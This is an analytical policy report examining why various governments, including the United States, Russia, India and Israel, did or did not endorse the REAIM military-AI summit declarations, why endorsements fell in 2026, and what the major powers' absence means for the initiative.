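The order of events also makes it doubtful that tensions with Europe caused the refusal to endorse. Before the Greenland crisis of early 2026, the administration had already abandoned the Political Declaration, which had no European host, and voted against a resolution sponsored by South Korea as well as the Netherlands. Good relations with Spain might have persuaded Washington to endorse as a small favour to its host, as it had for South Korea in 2024, but the administration probably had no wish of its own to endorse.

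### Freedom of action for the armed forces

The administration clearly wants its forces to adopt AI quickly and with few restrictions. The January strategy and the reference to "warfighters" in the explanation of vote are good evidence of this. If a defence department accepts no limit except the law, even a voluntary list of extra practices is a nuisance. Audit trails and risk assessments before deployment take time, and an official trying to speed up adoption won't want allies asking about them.

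Jin Liang of Beijing Daily gave a similar account after the summit. According to Geopolitechs, Jin argued that Washington feared losing its lead in military AI and its flexibility in deploying it. Jin's article is a Chinese view of a rival, so it isn't evidence of what American officials thought. It also treats the US decision as a refusal of binding rules, but the Pathways contains none. Jin also claimed that Washington prefers to make rules in small circles of allies. From Beijing's perspective, that fairly described the Political Declaration, but it doesn't describe an administration that let the declaration lapse and then didn't endorse a text that most of its allies did.

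The United States also wanted to preserve its military freedom when it endorsed the declarations in 2023 and 2024. The Biden administration opposed a ban on autonomous weapons too, but it thought voluntary norms were compatible with American military power, and perhaps useful to it, because they spread American practices to other armed forces. The new administration seems to see the same norms as a burden. The desire for military freedom therefore probably explains part of the change, but only together with this lower opinion of declarations.

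### How general is the refusal?

The administration's conduct since February 2026 suggests that its objection extends well beyond one summit. Just Security reports that the United States opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, where all member states can discuss disarmament. The United States gave much the same reasons as in November, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. In June the United States did not attend the Geneva exchange on military AI.

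These choices fit a general refusal of international commitments on military AI better than they fit a dispute with Spain or an objection to a particular paragraph in the Pathways. Of these explanations, only a general refusal also explains why Washington stopped supporting its own declaration. It holds even if the administration gave A Coruña little thought, because not endorsing required no action, whereas endorsing would have required someone in the administration to argue for it only weeks after the Department of War had ridiculed "utopian idealism".

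The United States has still supported some norms on military AI. It kept taking part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it initially supported a compromise on how to describe such weapons, according to Bruun and colleagues. In November 2026, during the week of the CCW's review conference, it opposed binding rules on these weapons but backed voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

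The difference may be how much control the United States has over the text. The CCW works by consensus, so the United States can block anything it dislikes there. In the General Assembly it can be outvoted, and at a summit it can only accept the host's document or decline to endorse it. The same was true in The Hague and Seoul, but Just Security notes that the United States was actively involved in those two summits, so it presumably had more influence over what the hosts wrote, influence it had given up by 2026.

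Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make the United States more open to a new UN process on military AI, but considers it almost certain that the present administration would not engage directly with one. The same doubt applies to the summits. Kenya could offer Washington an early say in the text for Nairobi, but that may not be enough, since the administration let Washington's own declaration lapse despite having as much influence over it as it could want.

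## Why is Russia absent, and why do India, Israel and others attend without endorsing?

Russia missed the first two summits because the hosts did not invite it, and it almost certainly would not have endorsed the declarations even if invited. India and Israel have attended without endorsing and appear never to have explained why in public. Brazil and South Africa have not given a reason either, and it is unclear which summits they attended. The best evidence for all these states is their UN statements on military AI. These show their general objections, but not why they did not endorse a particular declaration.

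### Did the hosts invite Russia?

The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague in 2023, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) reported that Russia was not invited to Seoul either. The Japan Times contradicted this on the Seoul summit's closing day by listing Russia with China and Israel among the participants that "refused" to back the Blueprint.

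The Japan Times was wrong about Russia, which may well have disliked the Blueprint but was not in Seoul to refuse it. Russia's own account confirms this. In a paper for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, it objected to talks that leave out major developers of AI weapons, including itself, and gave the "non-inclusive summits" as its main example.

The hosts do not seem to have published their reason for not inviting Russia. DW wrote that Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, while Reuters and The Korea Times mentioned the invasion without quite calling it the cause. DW's explanation is very likely right, since both founding governments condemned the invasion. But it can't be the hosts' only reason for excluding a state, because Iran also complained about its exclusion in 2023. A few governments told Afina that they wanted to know how the hosts decide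 whom to invite.

Spain appears not to have said whether it invited Russia to the 2026 summit in A Coruña. The only certain fact is that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not list Russia among the endorsers.

### Would Russia endorse if it had an invitation?

Russia rejects the concept of "responsible" use, which gives the summits their name. In its paper, it describes the concept as Western, with criteria unknown to international law, and considers any talks on such norms premature. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions on weapons with AI. It also objects to several terms that the summit texts use or come close to using, including "context-appropriate human control and judgement", reliability and traceability.

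Russia repeated these objections in the First Committee in November 2025, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Russia said the resolution on military AI promoted an "exclusively Western approach", exaggerated the risks and gave too large a role to campaigners, academics and companies. It also said the resolution encouraged non-inclusive formats, and named the summit as the leading example.

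Russia is closer to the summit texts on military practice than this language suggests. Its paper recommends testing at every stage of a system's life, training for operators, and a way for a person to stop a mission. It also makes the official who orders the use of a system responsible for the result. But Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control, and the talks to take place in the CCW's expert group, where the consensus rule lets it block a text.

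There are two reasons not to take the Russian statements entirely at face value. Russia wrote them after the hosts had excluded it twice, which gave it a strong motive to call the summits illegitimate. Its votes were also milder than its speech. It said it would abstain on the two paragraphs it accused of promoting the summits, and no state voted against either. Still, Russia opposed the UN resolutions of 2024 and 2025 as a whole, in a forum where it has a seat by right. Russia might therefore attend a summit if invited, much as it sent a representative to the Geneva exchange in June 2026, but it probably wouldn't endorse the declaration.

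So Russia probably would not have endorsed the declarations even if it had been invited. Excluding it may still have reduced support elsewhere, because it gives other governments a good argument that the forum is unrepresentative. Participants in the 2025 consultations noticed that certain states were missing and asked how the hosts could engage them, though Afina does not say which states they meant.

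### Three kinds of objection

Governments criticise texts on military AI on three main grounds. Some think a text restricts them too much, while others think it is too weak, especially compared with a binding treaty. A third complaint is that the forum may be unrepresentative or may draw work away from the UN. A host can't satisfy all of these critics by redrafting, because a milder text would please the first group but disappoint the second, and no rewording would change who takes part.

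Governments disagree in a similar way over the word "responsible". Some told Afina that they did not want international talks to encourage more lethal weapons, and others that adopting military AI was a responsible duty, given how wars are now fought.

The table sorts six governments' recorded objections. Most come from the November 2025 session or from the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which prints the views of 31 states. Only Russia named the summits. The other objections concern rules on military AI in general, so they are indirect evidence about the declarations.

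| State | The text restricts too much | The text is too weak | The forum is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No need for new restrictions | – | Summits are "non-inclusive"; the CCW group is best |
| India | Rules should not stigmatise technology or apply human rights law to armed conflict | – | Initiatives by small groups risk fragmentation |
| Israel | AI should not carry a stigma | – | – |
| Iran | "Responsible" use is a selective and restrictive idea | Prefers binding arrangements to political texts | Only the UN, by consensus |
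| Mexico | – | Wants clear wording on human control | Objects to recognition of talks among like-minded states |
| Indonesia | Rules should not limit developing countries' access to AI | Wants a legal framework and "meaningful" human control | Every state needs an equal voice |

A government can call for a treaty and still dislike the limits that other states would put in it. Iran prefers binding rules, but it also wants to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application" and to protect every state's right to develop new technologies.

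### India

India has probably endorsed none of the three declarations. CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare*, an article from an Indian defence think tank, says India did not support the Call to Action in 2023. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that India attended the Seoul summit without endorsing its declaration. Next IAS's *Military AI and the Urgency of Guardrails*, a page for Indian civil service exam candidates, lists India among the participants in A Coruña that did not sign.

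CENJOWS describes India's policy as "wait and watch", but it doesn't quote an official, and it wrongly includes China among the 2024 endorsers. The article argues against the policy. It says India should help write the rules now, because it had to seek changes to nuclear agreements after others had settled them.

India's position is fairly close to the summits' principles. Its *UNSG Submission*, written for the Secretary-General's report, says India is committed to responsible AI in the military domain and calls human judgement and oversight essential. India wants rules to cover the uses of AI, not the technology itself, and to respect national jurisdiction. It is also developing a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. A national policy of this kind should make endorsement easier, since several endorsing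 states told Afina that having one had helped them. Lack of preparation is therefore not a very convincing explanation for India not endorsing, least of all in 2026.

Human rights law is a more concrete obstacle for India, which does not accept obligations under it in armed conflict. Spain's foreign ministry lists compliance with that law among the key principles of the first two summits. At the UN, India could abstain on just the paragraphs about human rights law, an option the summits don't offer. But India has not publicly linked this reservation to the summits, and it may have had other reasons for not endorsing.

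India also has doubts about having so many forums. At the Geneva exchange in June 2026, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, warned that the growing number of initiatives among groups of states carried a "real risk of fragmentation", according to NDTV. He said these efforts should support established multilateral processes, not replace them. India co-sponsored the exchange, so it was willing to put some effort into the multilateral alternative.

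However, India does not favor every UN process. In December 2023, it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that opened a track parallel to the CCW talks (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), but it has continued to take part in the CCW group. Like Russia, India seems to prefer forums where it can block a decision, although it is much less hostile to the content of the summit texts.

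The objection to the forum is the better explanation of the two, because it applies to all three summits whatever the hosts wrote. It may also be easier to maintain in public than an objection to human rights law. India may also have been unwilling to accept limits before China, its larger rival. That could have mattered in 2024 and 2026, but in 2023 China endorsed and India did not.

### Israel

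Israel attended the first two summits but endorsed neither declaration. TechSpot claimed that everyone at The Hague except Israel had signed. That was probably right about Israel but wrong about the others, since only 57 states endorsed and Gizmodo quoted the summit's count of 80 government representatives. Israel is not on the 2026 list, and it is unclear whether it sent a delegation to A Coruña.

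Israel's refusal to endorse the summit declarations is surprising because it accepts much of their content. In its contribution to the Secretary-General's report, Israel recommends legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and measures for responsible use throughout a system's life. It also says it recently endorsed the US-led Political Declaration and looks forward to meetings of the endorsing states. Its reservations are mild. It wants a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" that takes military necessity into account, and it warns against stigmatising a technology that could help armies obey the laws of war.

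Israel's government has given no reason for not endorsing the summit declarations. It also did not explain why it supported the UN's 2024 resolution on military AI but opposed the next one. In the November 2025 UN session, its delegate explained Israel's position on cybersecurity and on disarmament and development, but did not mention military AI.

Israel endorsed none of the three declarations. The Blueprint's nuclear clause may have been an obstacle, because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and may not want to endorse a sentence about controlling them. The other two declarations had no such clause, so it does not explain why Israel did not endorse them.

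Public scrutiny may also have played a part. Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza has drawn heavy criticism. CENJOWS cites Israeli intelligence officers who told journalists that they spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. Campaigners attend the summits and would ask an endorsing government about such practices. Members of the Political Declaration talk in private, which could explain why Israel accepted that text but not the summit text. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain Israel's decision at The Hague well, because that summit took place eight months before the war in Gaza began.

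Deference to Washington explains even less. Israel's UN votes on military AI changed when American votes did, but the United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 summit declarations and Israel did not.

### Brazil, South Africa and the Latin American critics

There is little evidence about Brazil and South Africa. WebJosh, a minor website, reported that neither signed the Call to Action, and neither is on the 2026 list. Accounts of the three summits do not show whether either government attended. According to Chile's contribution to the UN report, Brazil sent representatives to a June 2024 workshop in Chile, which the Dutch and South Korean governments sponsored before the Seoul summit.

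Neither country is among the 31 whose views the UN published, and neither explained its vote on military AI in the November session. No reason for their absence is on record, and even their general positions on military AI can only be guessed from their votes.

Afina does not name the Latin American and Caribbean governments that objected to the Blueprint's nuclear clause, so Brazil may not have been one of them. The region does not have a single view. Chile endorsed all three declarations, and its contribution to the UN repeated the nuclear clause almost word for word, including the proviso about the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The clause also can't explain why Brazil is missing from the 2023 and 2026 lists, because neither of those declarations contained it.

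Mexico, which is not on the 2026 list either, has been much more open about its doubts. It voted for the UN resolution in November 2025 but objected to the phrase "responsible use", because states had never agreed on what it meant and the sponsors had decided for them. It said the discussion was lopsided between countries that already use military AI and those that don't, and criticised the resistance to clear language on human control. Mexico was objecting to a weak text and an unequal process, so a more permissive summit declaration would only strengthen its objections.

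South Africa, one of the continent's largest military powers, has stayed away, which is harder to explain because the regional evidence mostly points towards support. Participants in the African consultation welcomed the declarations' attention to armed groups that might acquire AI, and many African governments were developing their own strategies.

### Indonesia and the Gulf states

Indonesia did not endorse in 2026, and it is unclear whether it attended. Its contribution to the UN report is one of the more demanding. Indonesia calls for urgent legal and regulatory frameworks, legal reviews from procurement onwards, and an agreement on what "meaningful" human control requires in practice. It says every state must have an equal voice in the rules, whatever its level of AI development, and worries that rules could restrict developing countries' access to the technology.

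Indonesia would therefore probably find the Pathways too weak and the process too narrow, but it has not said so about the summits. Two of its neighbours, Singapore and the Philippines, endorsed in 2026. A government can want stronger and more inclusive rules and still endorse, so this explanation is incomplete.

The Gulf monarchies have said even less. None of them is among the 31 states in the UN report. Saudi Arabia abstained on the military AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 and did not explain its vote in the November 2025 session. The Korea Times lists an academic from the University of Dubai among the speakers in Seoul, but this does not show that the Emirati government sent a delegation.

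Secrecy is the most plausible regional concern. Afina reports that participants from West Asia and the Middle East in particular pointed to a tension between national security and demands for transparency. But Bahrain endorsed the Political Declaration and helped lead its work on testing and safeguards, so it had no general objection to detailed practices. It may have preferred to discuss them only among governments, but it has not said why it did not join the Spanish list.

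### Austria and Ireland in 2023

Austria and Ireland may have stayed out of the Call to Action because they thought it was too weak, though neither seems to have said so publicly. This explanation has more support in Austria's case, because Austria told the UN that it wants a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The Call to Action contained nothing about human control over force, so it must have looked weak to a government with that aim.

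Austria's next decision fits the same explanation. Its contribution to the UN report confirms that it endorsed the Blueprint, which did refer to human control over the use of force. Austria also endorsed a separate declaration in Paris on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapons.

But even if weakness was the problem in 2023, Austria has since accepted texts that fall well short of what it wants. By January 2024 it had joined the Political Declaration, which leaves states free to develop autonomous weapons. It then endorsed the Pathways, which dropped the Blueprint's reference to control over force. Austria told the UN that it expects these efforts to contribute to internationally agreed norms, so it seems to regard a weak declaration as a step towards firmer rules rather than a substitute for them.

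Ireland did not send the UN a national contribution, so the main evidence that it shares Austria's motive is their similar record of endorsements. A slow clearance process could explain one missing endorsement at a first summit equally well.

### Why does Pakistan endorse when India does not?

Pakistan endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways, and in June 2025 it co-hosted a regional consultation in Islamabad to prepare for the Spanish summit. Like India, it has nuclear weapons, a large army and a long conflict with its neighbour, so these factors alone cannot explain India's refusal.

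The most likely difference is in how India and Pakistan regard arms control. In the November 2025 session, Pakistan introduced three resolutions on regional disarmament and confidence-building. India cast the only vote against the one that favoured a balance of forces at lower levels of armament. It argued that states have security concerns beyond their own region and called a regional balance "unrealistic and unacceptable".

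Pakistan is the weaker military power, so it has an interest in norms that would apply to both countries. India has less to gain from them, especially since it also has to consider China. This is an inference from votes on other subjects, so it is only moderately strong. It fits Pakistan's willingness to help run the consultations, which gave Pakistan some influence over a process India had declined to support. Pakistan's role as a co-host could have given India another small reason to be wary, though no Indian official appears to have said so.

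## Why did fewer states endorse in 2026?

The fall in endorsements outside the United States and China has more than one cause. Slow approval at home explains part of it, since ten states endorsed after the summit. Unease about a more concrete text probably also contributed, and four states near Russia may have had reasons of their own. The summit's delay and competition from the UN are weaker explanations. These explanations are all inferred, because none of the governments that dropped out appears to have given its reasons in public.

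### Which states dropped out

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers of the Call to Action. Of these, 33 are also on the list of 2026 endorsers kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and 24 are not. Another 12 states are only on the 2026 list. They include Hungary, although Javadi and Onderco's account implies that it had also endorsed in 2023.

| Group | 2023 | 2026 | Left | Joined |
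|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 24 | 22 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia | Austria, Hungary, Ireland |
| Rest of Europe, the Caucasus and Turkey | 11 | 9 | Azerbaijan, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia | Albania, Iceland, Ukraine |
| Arab states | 8 | 1 | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen | None |
| Asia-Pacific, without China | 6 | 6 | Malaysia, Mongolia | Pakistan, Philippines |
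| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 3 | Rwanda, Zimbabwe | Ghana, Kenya, Senegal |
| Latin America | 3 | 3 | El Salvador | Panama |
| Canada, China, United States | 3 | 1 | China, United States | None |

The number of endorsing states fell by 12 between the first summit and the third. China and the United States account for two of these and the Arab states for seven. Morocco is the only Arab endorser left. This was the largest regional loss, although commentary on A Coruña was mostly about Washington and Europe. In the Asia-Pacific (without China), sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America together, the number of endorsers rose from 11 to 12.

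These figures leave out the 2024 summit because South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced 61 supporters of the Blueprint without naming them. At least 16 of the 61 have not endorsed the Pathways, but the United States is the only one that outsiders can identify with confidence. Some of the other states in the table may have already declined to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. If so, events in 2025 and 2026 don't explain their decision.

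### Uncertainty about Washington

Several delegates and attendees told Reuters that some countries hesitated because they did not know what transatlantic ties would look like in the coming months and years. According to Horowitz and Kahn, a government that is unsure where it will stand with the great powers may find it hard to sign a statement of principle that those powers might oppose.

America's allies dropped out less often than other states, the opposite of what we would expect if this were the general cause. Apart from the United States and China, 55 states endorsed in 2023. Thirty-one of them are now in NATO or have a defence treaty with the United States in the Pacific, and 24 of those (77%) endorsed again in 2026. Only nine of the other 24 states (38%) did. The comparison is imperfect because American allies also tend to be close to the governments that run the summits. South Korea,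 for example, could hardly have abandoned a series it co-founded. But Japan relies on American nuclear deterrence and Ukraine on American intelligence, and both endorsed. Denmark also endorsed, during its dispute with Washington over Greenland.

The explanation fits NATO's eastern flank better. In the Government of Sweden's *Gdańsk Declaration* (2026), the leaders of Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Sweden called the flank the "first line of defence" against an armed attack. Four of these seven states did not endorse the Pathways, compared with only one of the EU's other 20 members, Slovakia. If the five non-endorsers were distributed at random among the 27 members, the chance of at least four being in this group would be less than 1%. The Baltic states have also been open about their dependence on American troops. A month after the Seoul summit, the Baltic Assembly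 (2024), in which their parliaments cooperate, stressed the "need for a permanent US presence".

A wish for military freedom explains the cluster at least as well. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, along with Finland, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. A government that has just given up one set of limits on its forces has an obvious reason not to accept another, whatever it thinks Washington wants. Neither explanation fits every country. Finland endorsed even though it has left the same treaty and has a longer border with Russia than any other EU member, and Romania endorsed even though it hosts an American missile defence base.

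The loss of American advocacy may also have reduced endorsements. Just Security wrote before the A Coruña summit that the series had lost a high-profile supporter. Perhaps some governments endorsed in 2023 partly because American diplomats wanted them to. That could explain the endorsements by Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar, which have all hosted American forces, but it is a poor explanation for Yemen or Zimbabwe. Nobody has shown that American lobbying persuaded any of these states to endorse.

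### Approval that came late

Slow approval at home may have kept some states from endorsing at the summit, because the timetable was tight. Ministers were due to finalise the text on the second day, according to Just Security, and the hosts were to announce the endorsers at the end of that day. Ten more states had endorsed by July, as would be expected if slow approval was the problem.

Ministries were slow in 2024 too, but 61 states still endorsed the Blueprint by the close of the Seoul summit. Slow approval can explain the fall only if it was slower in 2026, perhaps because a text about procurement and record-keeping had to pass through more offices. The 2026 summit closed with 26 fewer endorsements than Seoul, and slow approval would account for only ten of these even if it delayed every state that endorsed late.

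The late endorsements are also ambiguous evidence. A government that hesitated in February because of the Greenland crisis could have endorsed in April, once relations had calmed down. Without a date for each endorsement, there is no way to tell whether a government was cautious or just slow.

Staff turnover may also have contributed. Many states said in the consultations that a lack of institutional memory hindered endorsement, because the officials who handle the subject keep changing posts. Turnover would roughly fit the pattern outside Europe and the Arab world, where El Salvador, Rwanda and Zimbabwe left while Panama, Ghana and Senegal joined. It is a less convincing explanation for North Macedonia, whose defence minister went to A Coruña.

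### A more concrete text

Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. This is the only explanation on record from someone who advised on the process. Spain, the host, said in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* that it was time for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps".

Governments had given the host conflicting advice. Afina writes that a large share of the participants in the consultations wanted to move beyond high-level commitments. Some wanted the 2026 document itself to stay relatively general, while others thought it needed detail to be of any use to national ministries.

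Several requests in the REAIM Pathways go further than the Blueprint and could have put off a state that had accepted the earlier text.

| New or more specific request | Possible objection | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trails and incident reporting | Records of failures could reach courts, parliaments or adversaries | The text does not require a state to report to anyone abroad |
| Digital forensics, after-action reviews and investigations | Investigators could examine individual strikes | States need only "consider" such measures |
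| Testing requirements in procurement | A buyer may not get the necessary data from a foreign supplier | The requirements should be "proportionate to intended benefits and risks" |
| A national focal point | Ministries would have to agree on who is in charge | The text only encourages it |
| Visits to facilities | Loss of secrecy | Only "where feasible and consistent with national security" |

The request for audit trails and incident reporting is the most likely deterrent. The Blueprint included no request this specific, and the Pathways calls on states to "maintain" them without the softening words used in most of its other requests. This could have mattered particularly in the Middle East, where officials had already worried about transparency in the consultations. The Arab states then accounted for the largest regional loss of endorsements.

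Several facts limit this explanation. Participants in the consultations suggested incident reporting, audits and reviews by third parties to build confidence, and these measures were popular in every region. Governments in the global South, which mostly expect to buy military AI from others, asked for guidance on how to procure it responsibly. Ukraine, which is using these systems in a war, endorsed. Officials in Seoul had described the Blueprint as more action-oriented than its predecessor, as Lee reported, yet support rose that year.

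Spain's omissions may have mattered as much as its additions. The REAIM Blueprint stressed that work on responsible AI should "not hamper" research, development and innovation. It also called for discussions to take into account that states "come from different security environments". The Pathways contains neither reassurance, which could have bothered governments that were rearming quickly. This explanation fits Poland and the Baltic states fairly well, but no delegate is on record as complaining about the omissions.

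### What governments said about the summits in 2025

In the consultations, many governments valued the meetings for benefits they could get without endorsing a third declaration. They liked the informal setting and especially the access to companies, which let them find out what the technology could do. African participants reported that many of the continent's strategies on military AI dated from 2024 and 2025, and took this as a sign that the 2024 consultations had worked. Others said that the summits had informed their legal reviews of weapons.

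They had several complaints besides the nuclear clause and slow clearance. Some thought the earlier declarations paid too little attention to the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. Others wanted the texts to define the human role more exactly, and asked whether merely pressing a button counts as meaningful human involvement. Several states felt that the organisers had left defence officials out of the discussions. Governments with opposite views on what "responsible" AI means agreed that the summit series needed a clear long-term strategy, so they could tell whether their policies would still fit it later.

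The Pathways addresses only some of this. It recognises "existing asymmetries" between countries and calls for capacity-building, including regional centres and technology cooperation. But it lets the degree of human involvement depend on context, and its final paragraph only asks future hosts to strengthen links with industry, which is a weak strategy. Across sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, where one might expect the capacity-building language to help most, the number of endorsers rose only from five in 2023 to six in 2026, out of more than 80 countries.

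### The delay

The third summit slipped from the second half of 2025 to February 2026, and RSIS argues that the series lost momentum in the meantime. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, still gave the date as September 2025. RSIS calls the delay inadvertent but does not explain its cause.

The length of the gap between the Seoul and A Coruña summits can't have reduced support much by itself. Support grew between The Hague and Seoul, which were nearly 19 months apart, and A Coruña followed Seoul by less than 17 months, even with the delay. The hosts also stayed in contact with governments for most of that time, through consultations in May, June, August and December 2025.

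The delay mattered more because, between September 2025 and the summit, the United States voted against the second UN resolution on military AI, the Department of War published its new strategy, and the Greenland crisis of early 2026 began. An earlier summit might have avoided the worst of the transatlantic tension, but it would still have taken place under the Trump administration.

### Competition from the UN

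The UN may have reduced endorsements by offering governments another forum for discussing military AI. In August 2025 the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated and inclusive process on the subject. Just before the A Coruña summit, an article in Just Security suggested that the Geneva exchange, then four months away, could lead to an open-ended working group, a UN body in which every member state can take part. Governments that expected the main negotiations to happen at the UN had less reason to put effort into a summit text.

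RSIS rejects this explanation because the same two governments sponsor both the summits and the UN process, but other governments can still choose between them. In the consultations, a significant number of states thought the summits might have to change their structure and aims to leave more room for the UN.

UN talks may compete with the summits for states' time more than for their loyalty. Just Security warned in July 2026 of "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space that states of all sizes struggled to follow. Delegations with few staff may have stopped dealing with texts from outside the UN.

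Voting records are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Besides China and the United States, 22 states endorsed in 2023 but not in 2026, and none of them voted against resolution 80/58 or abstained on it. Neither did any of the 45 states that endorsed in 2026, so support for the UN doesn't distinguish the two groups. The size of a country's diplomatic service doesn't distinguish them well either. Overstretched ministries could explain why Montenegro and Moldova dropped out, but Poland, Malaysia and Qatar did too. Meanwhile, Malta endorsed again and Iceland joined for the first time.

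## Does it matter that major powers do not endorse?

The absence of the major powers matters a good deal for measures that need a rival's cooperation, such as crisis hotlines, but much less for testing, training and legal reviews, which a state can adopt alone. Nobody seems to have shown that endorsing a summit declaration changes what armed forces do, so it is unclear how much restraint the missing endorsements would have brought.

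### The case that it matters

The states with the largest military AI programmes can do the most harm with them. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe several recent cases, all involving states that have not endorsed the Pathways. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths there from a weapon with no human involvement. American and Israeli forces have used AI to select targets in the war with Iran. An American strike hit a school, allegedly because an algorithm picked the target using outdated data and no human caught the error. Restraint by these governments would probably protect more civilians than restraint by Luxembourg or Malta, which have both endorsed the Pathways.

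These cases don't show that endorsement would have helped, though. The United States had endorsed two summit declarations and launched a declaration of its own before the strike on the school. UN investigators see reasonable grounds to believe the strike may have been a war crime, which would mean it broke law that already bound American forces.

A rival's absence can also discourage other states from limiting their own military AI. The Dutch defence minister, Brekelmans, described this in A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma". According to Dawn, he told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made both developing AI and working on its responsible use more urgent. If China had endorsed, the dilemma would have remained, because the declarations provide no way to check what a state does afterwards.

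The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a useful precedent. Bruun and colleagues mention it as an example of how states could take the talks on autonomous weapons outside the UN. It had been in force for more than 25 years without the United States, China or Russia when five states near Russia's border withdrew in 2025. So rules can survive for a long time without the major powers, but the members that feel most threatened may abandon them.

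Few of the 45 states on the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs have a serious rival that has also endorsed. Ukraine endorsed without Russia, Pakistan without India, South Korea without North Korea, and Armenia without Azerbaijan. Greece and Turkey are the clearest exception. Governments are evidently sometimes willing to endorse when a rival has not. But endorsement requires little of a state, so these examples don't show that Ukraine or South Korea would accept a real military disadvantage.

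### What the endorsers can do without them

Most of the measures in the REAIM Pathways do not depend on a rival adopting them too. A force that finds a fault in its own targeting software before a war is better off even if its enemy never tests anything. The table separates what the endorsers can gain by themselves from what they would probably lack without the major powers.

| Measure in the Pathways | Gain for the endorsers alone | Missing without the major powers |
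|---|---|---|
| Testing and training | Fewer failures in their own forces | Possibly test data for systems they buy abroad |
| Legal reviews | Earlier warning of unlawful weapons | Any effect on weapons the major powers use |
| Sharing policies and review methods | Models for ministries that have none | Lessons from the largest programmes |
| Crisis communication | A channel for disputes between endorsers | A channel between Washington, Beijing and Moscow |
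| Capacity-building | Regional centres and exchanges of good practice | American and Chinese money and expertise |

Horowitz and Kahn make the strongest case for continuing the summits without the United States and China. They argue that armed forces are adopting AI now and mostly want to know how to use it safely. If the summits faded, they argue, states would deploy it under haphazard policies, or none, and would lose a chance to learn from one another. Middle powers created the summits and have always led them, so Horowitz and Kahn think these states should use them to develop rules and build capacity, including some of the work that stopped when the US-led Political Declaration stalled. They accept that this makes a broad international consensus less likely, but think waiting for US policy to settle would be a mistake.

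Harjani and Liu, writing for RSIS, also think middle powers can sustain the summits, but they are more worried about the fall in endorsements. They treat the number of endorsers as a "barometer" of support for limits on military AI, and warn that states will pursue strategic advantage unconstrained unless future summits find concrete ways to put limits into practice. Middle powers can make their own forces more careful, but they can't remove that risk by themselves, because the risk of accidental escalation between the United States and China would still depend on how those two governments behave.

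The endorsers' independence also has practical limits. Cole and Wilkinson note that the United Kingdom relies on American technology and announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September 2026, partly to help their forces work together. Some British policymakers worry about this dependence, including a possible "kill switch". If British forces use American systems, the safety of those systems will depend partly on how American developers and officials test them. An agreement among middle powers can't require the United States to do that testing or share the results.

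### The price of including the major powers

The United States and China still endorse some declarations on AI. Sixteen days after the A Coruña summit closed, they were among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI at a civilian summit in New Delhi, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The text contained no concrete commitments. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told reporters that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", Dawn reported. The New Delhi declaration shows that endorsement by both powers can be a poor measure of what a declaration achieves. It doesn't prove that a vaguer military text would have won them over, because the subject was different.

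The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have a different drawback. The major powers take part, and the expert group has agreed by consensus that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. That is an advantage over a summit text those powers can ignore. But the talks have lasted more than a decade. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States still insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, although most states wanted to delete it. Critics feared the word would leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

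In September 2026, 128 countries in these talks finally agreed on a text defining the weapons, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports. The group works by consensus, so the major powers taking part must at least have chosen not to block it. The agreement is only a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and campaigners complained that leading countries were stalling. Still, it is better evidence of common ground with the major powers than anything the summits have produced since 2024. The summits have covered more subjects, though, such as procurement and training, and have done so faster.

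### Has endorsement changed anyone's conduct?

The A Coruña summit aimed to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026). By that standard, what endorsers do afterwards matters more than how many there are. The clearest evidence that a declaration had this effect would be a government adopting a testing rule or a legal review procedure and citing the declaration as the reason. No endorser has clearly done this on record.

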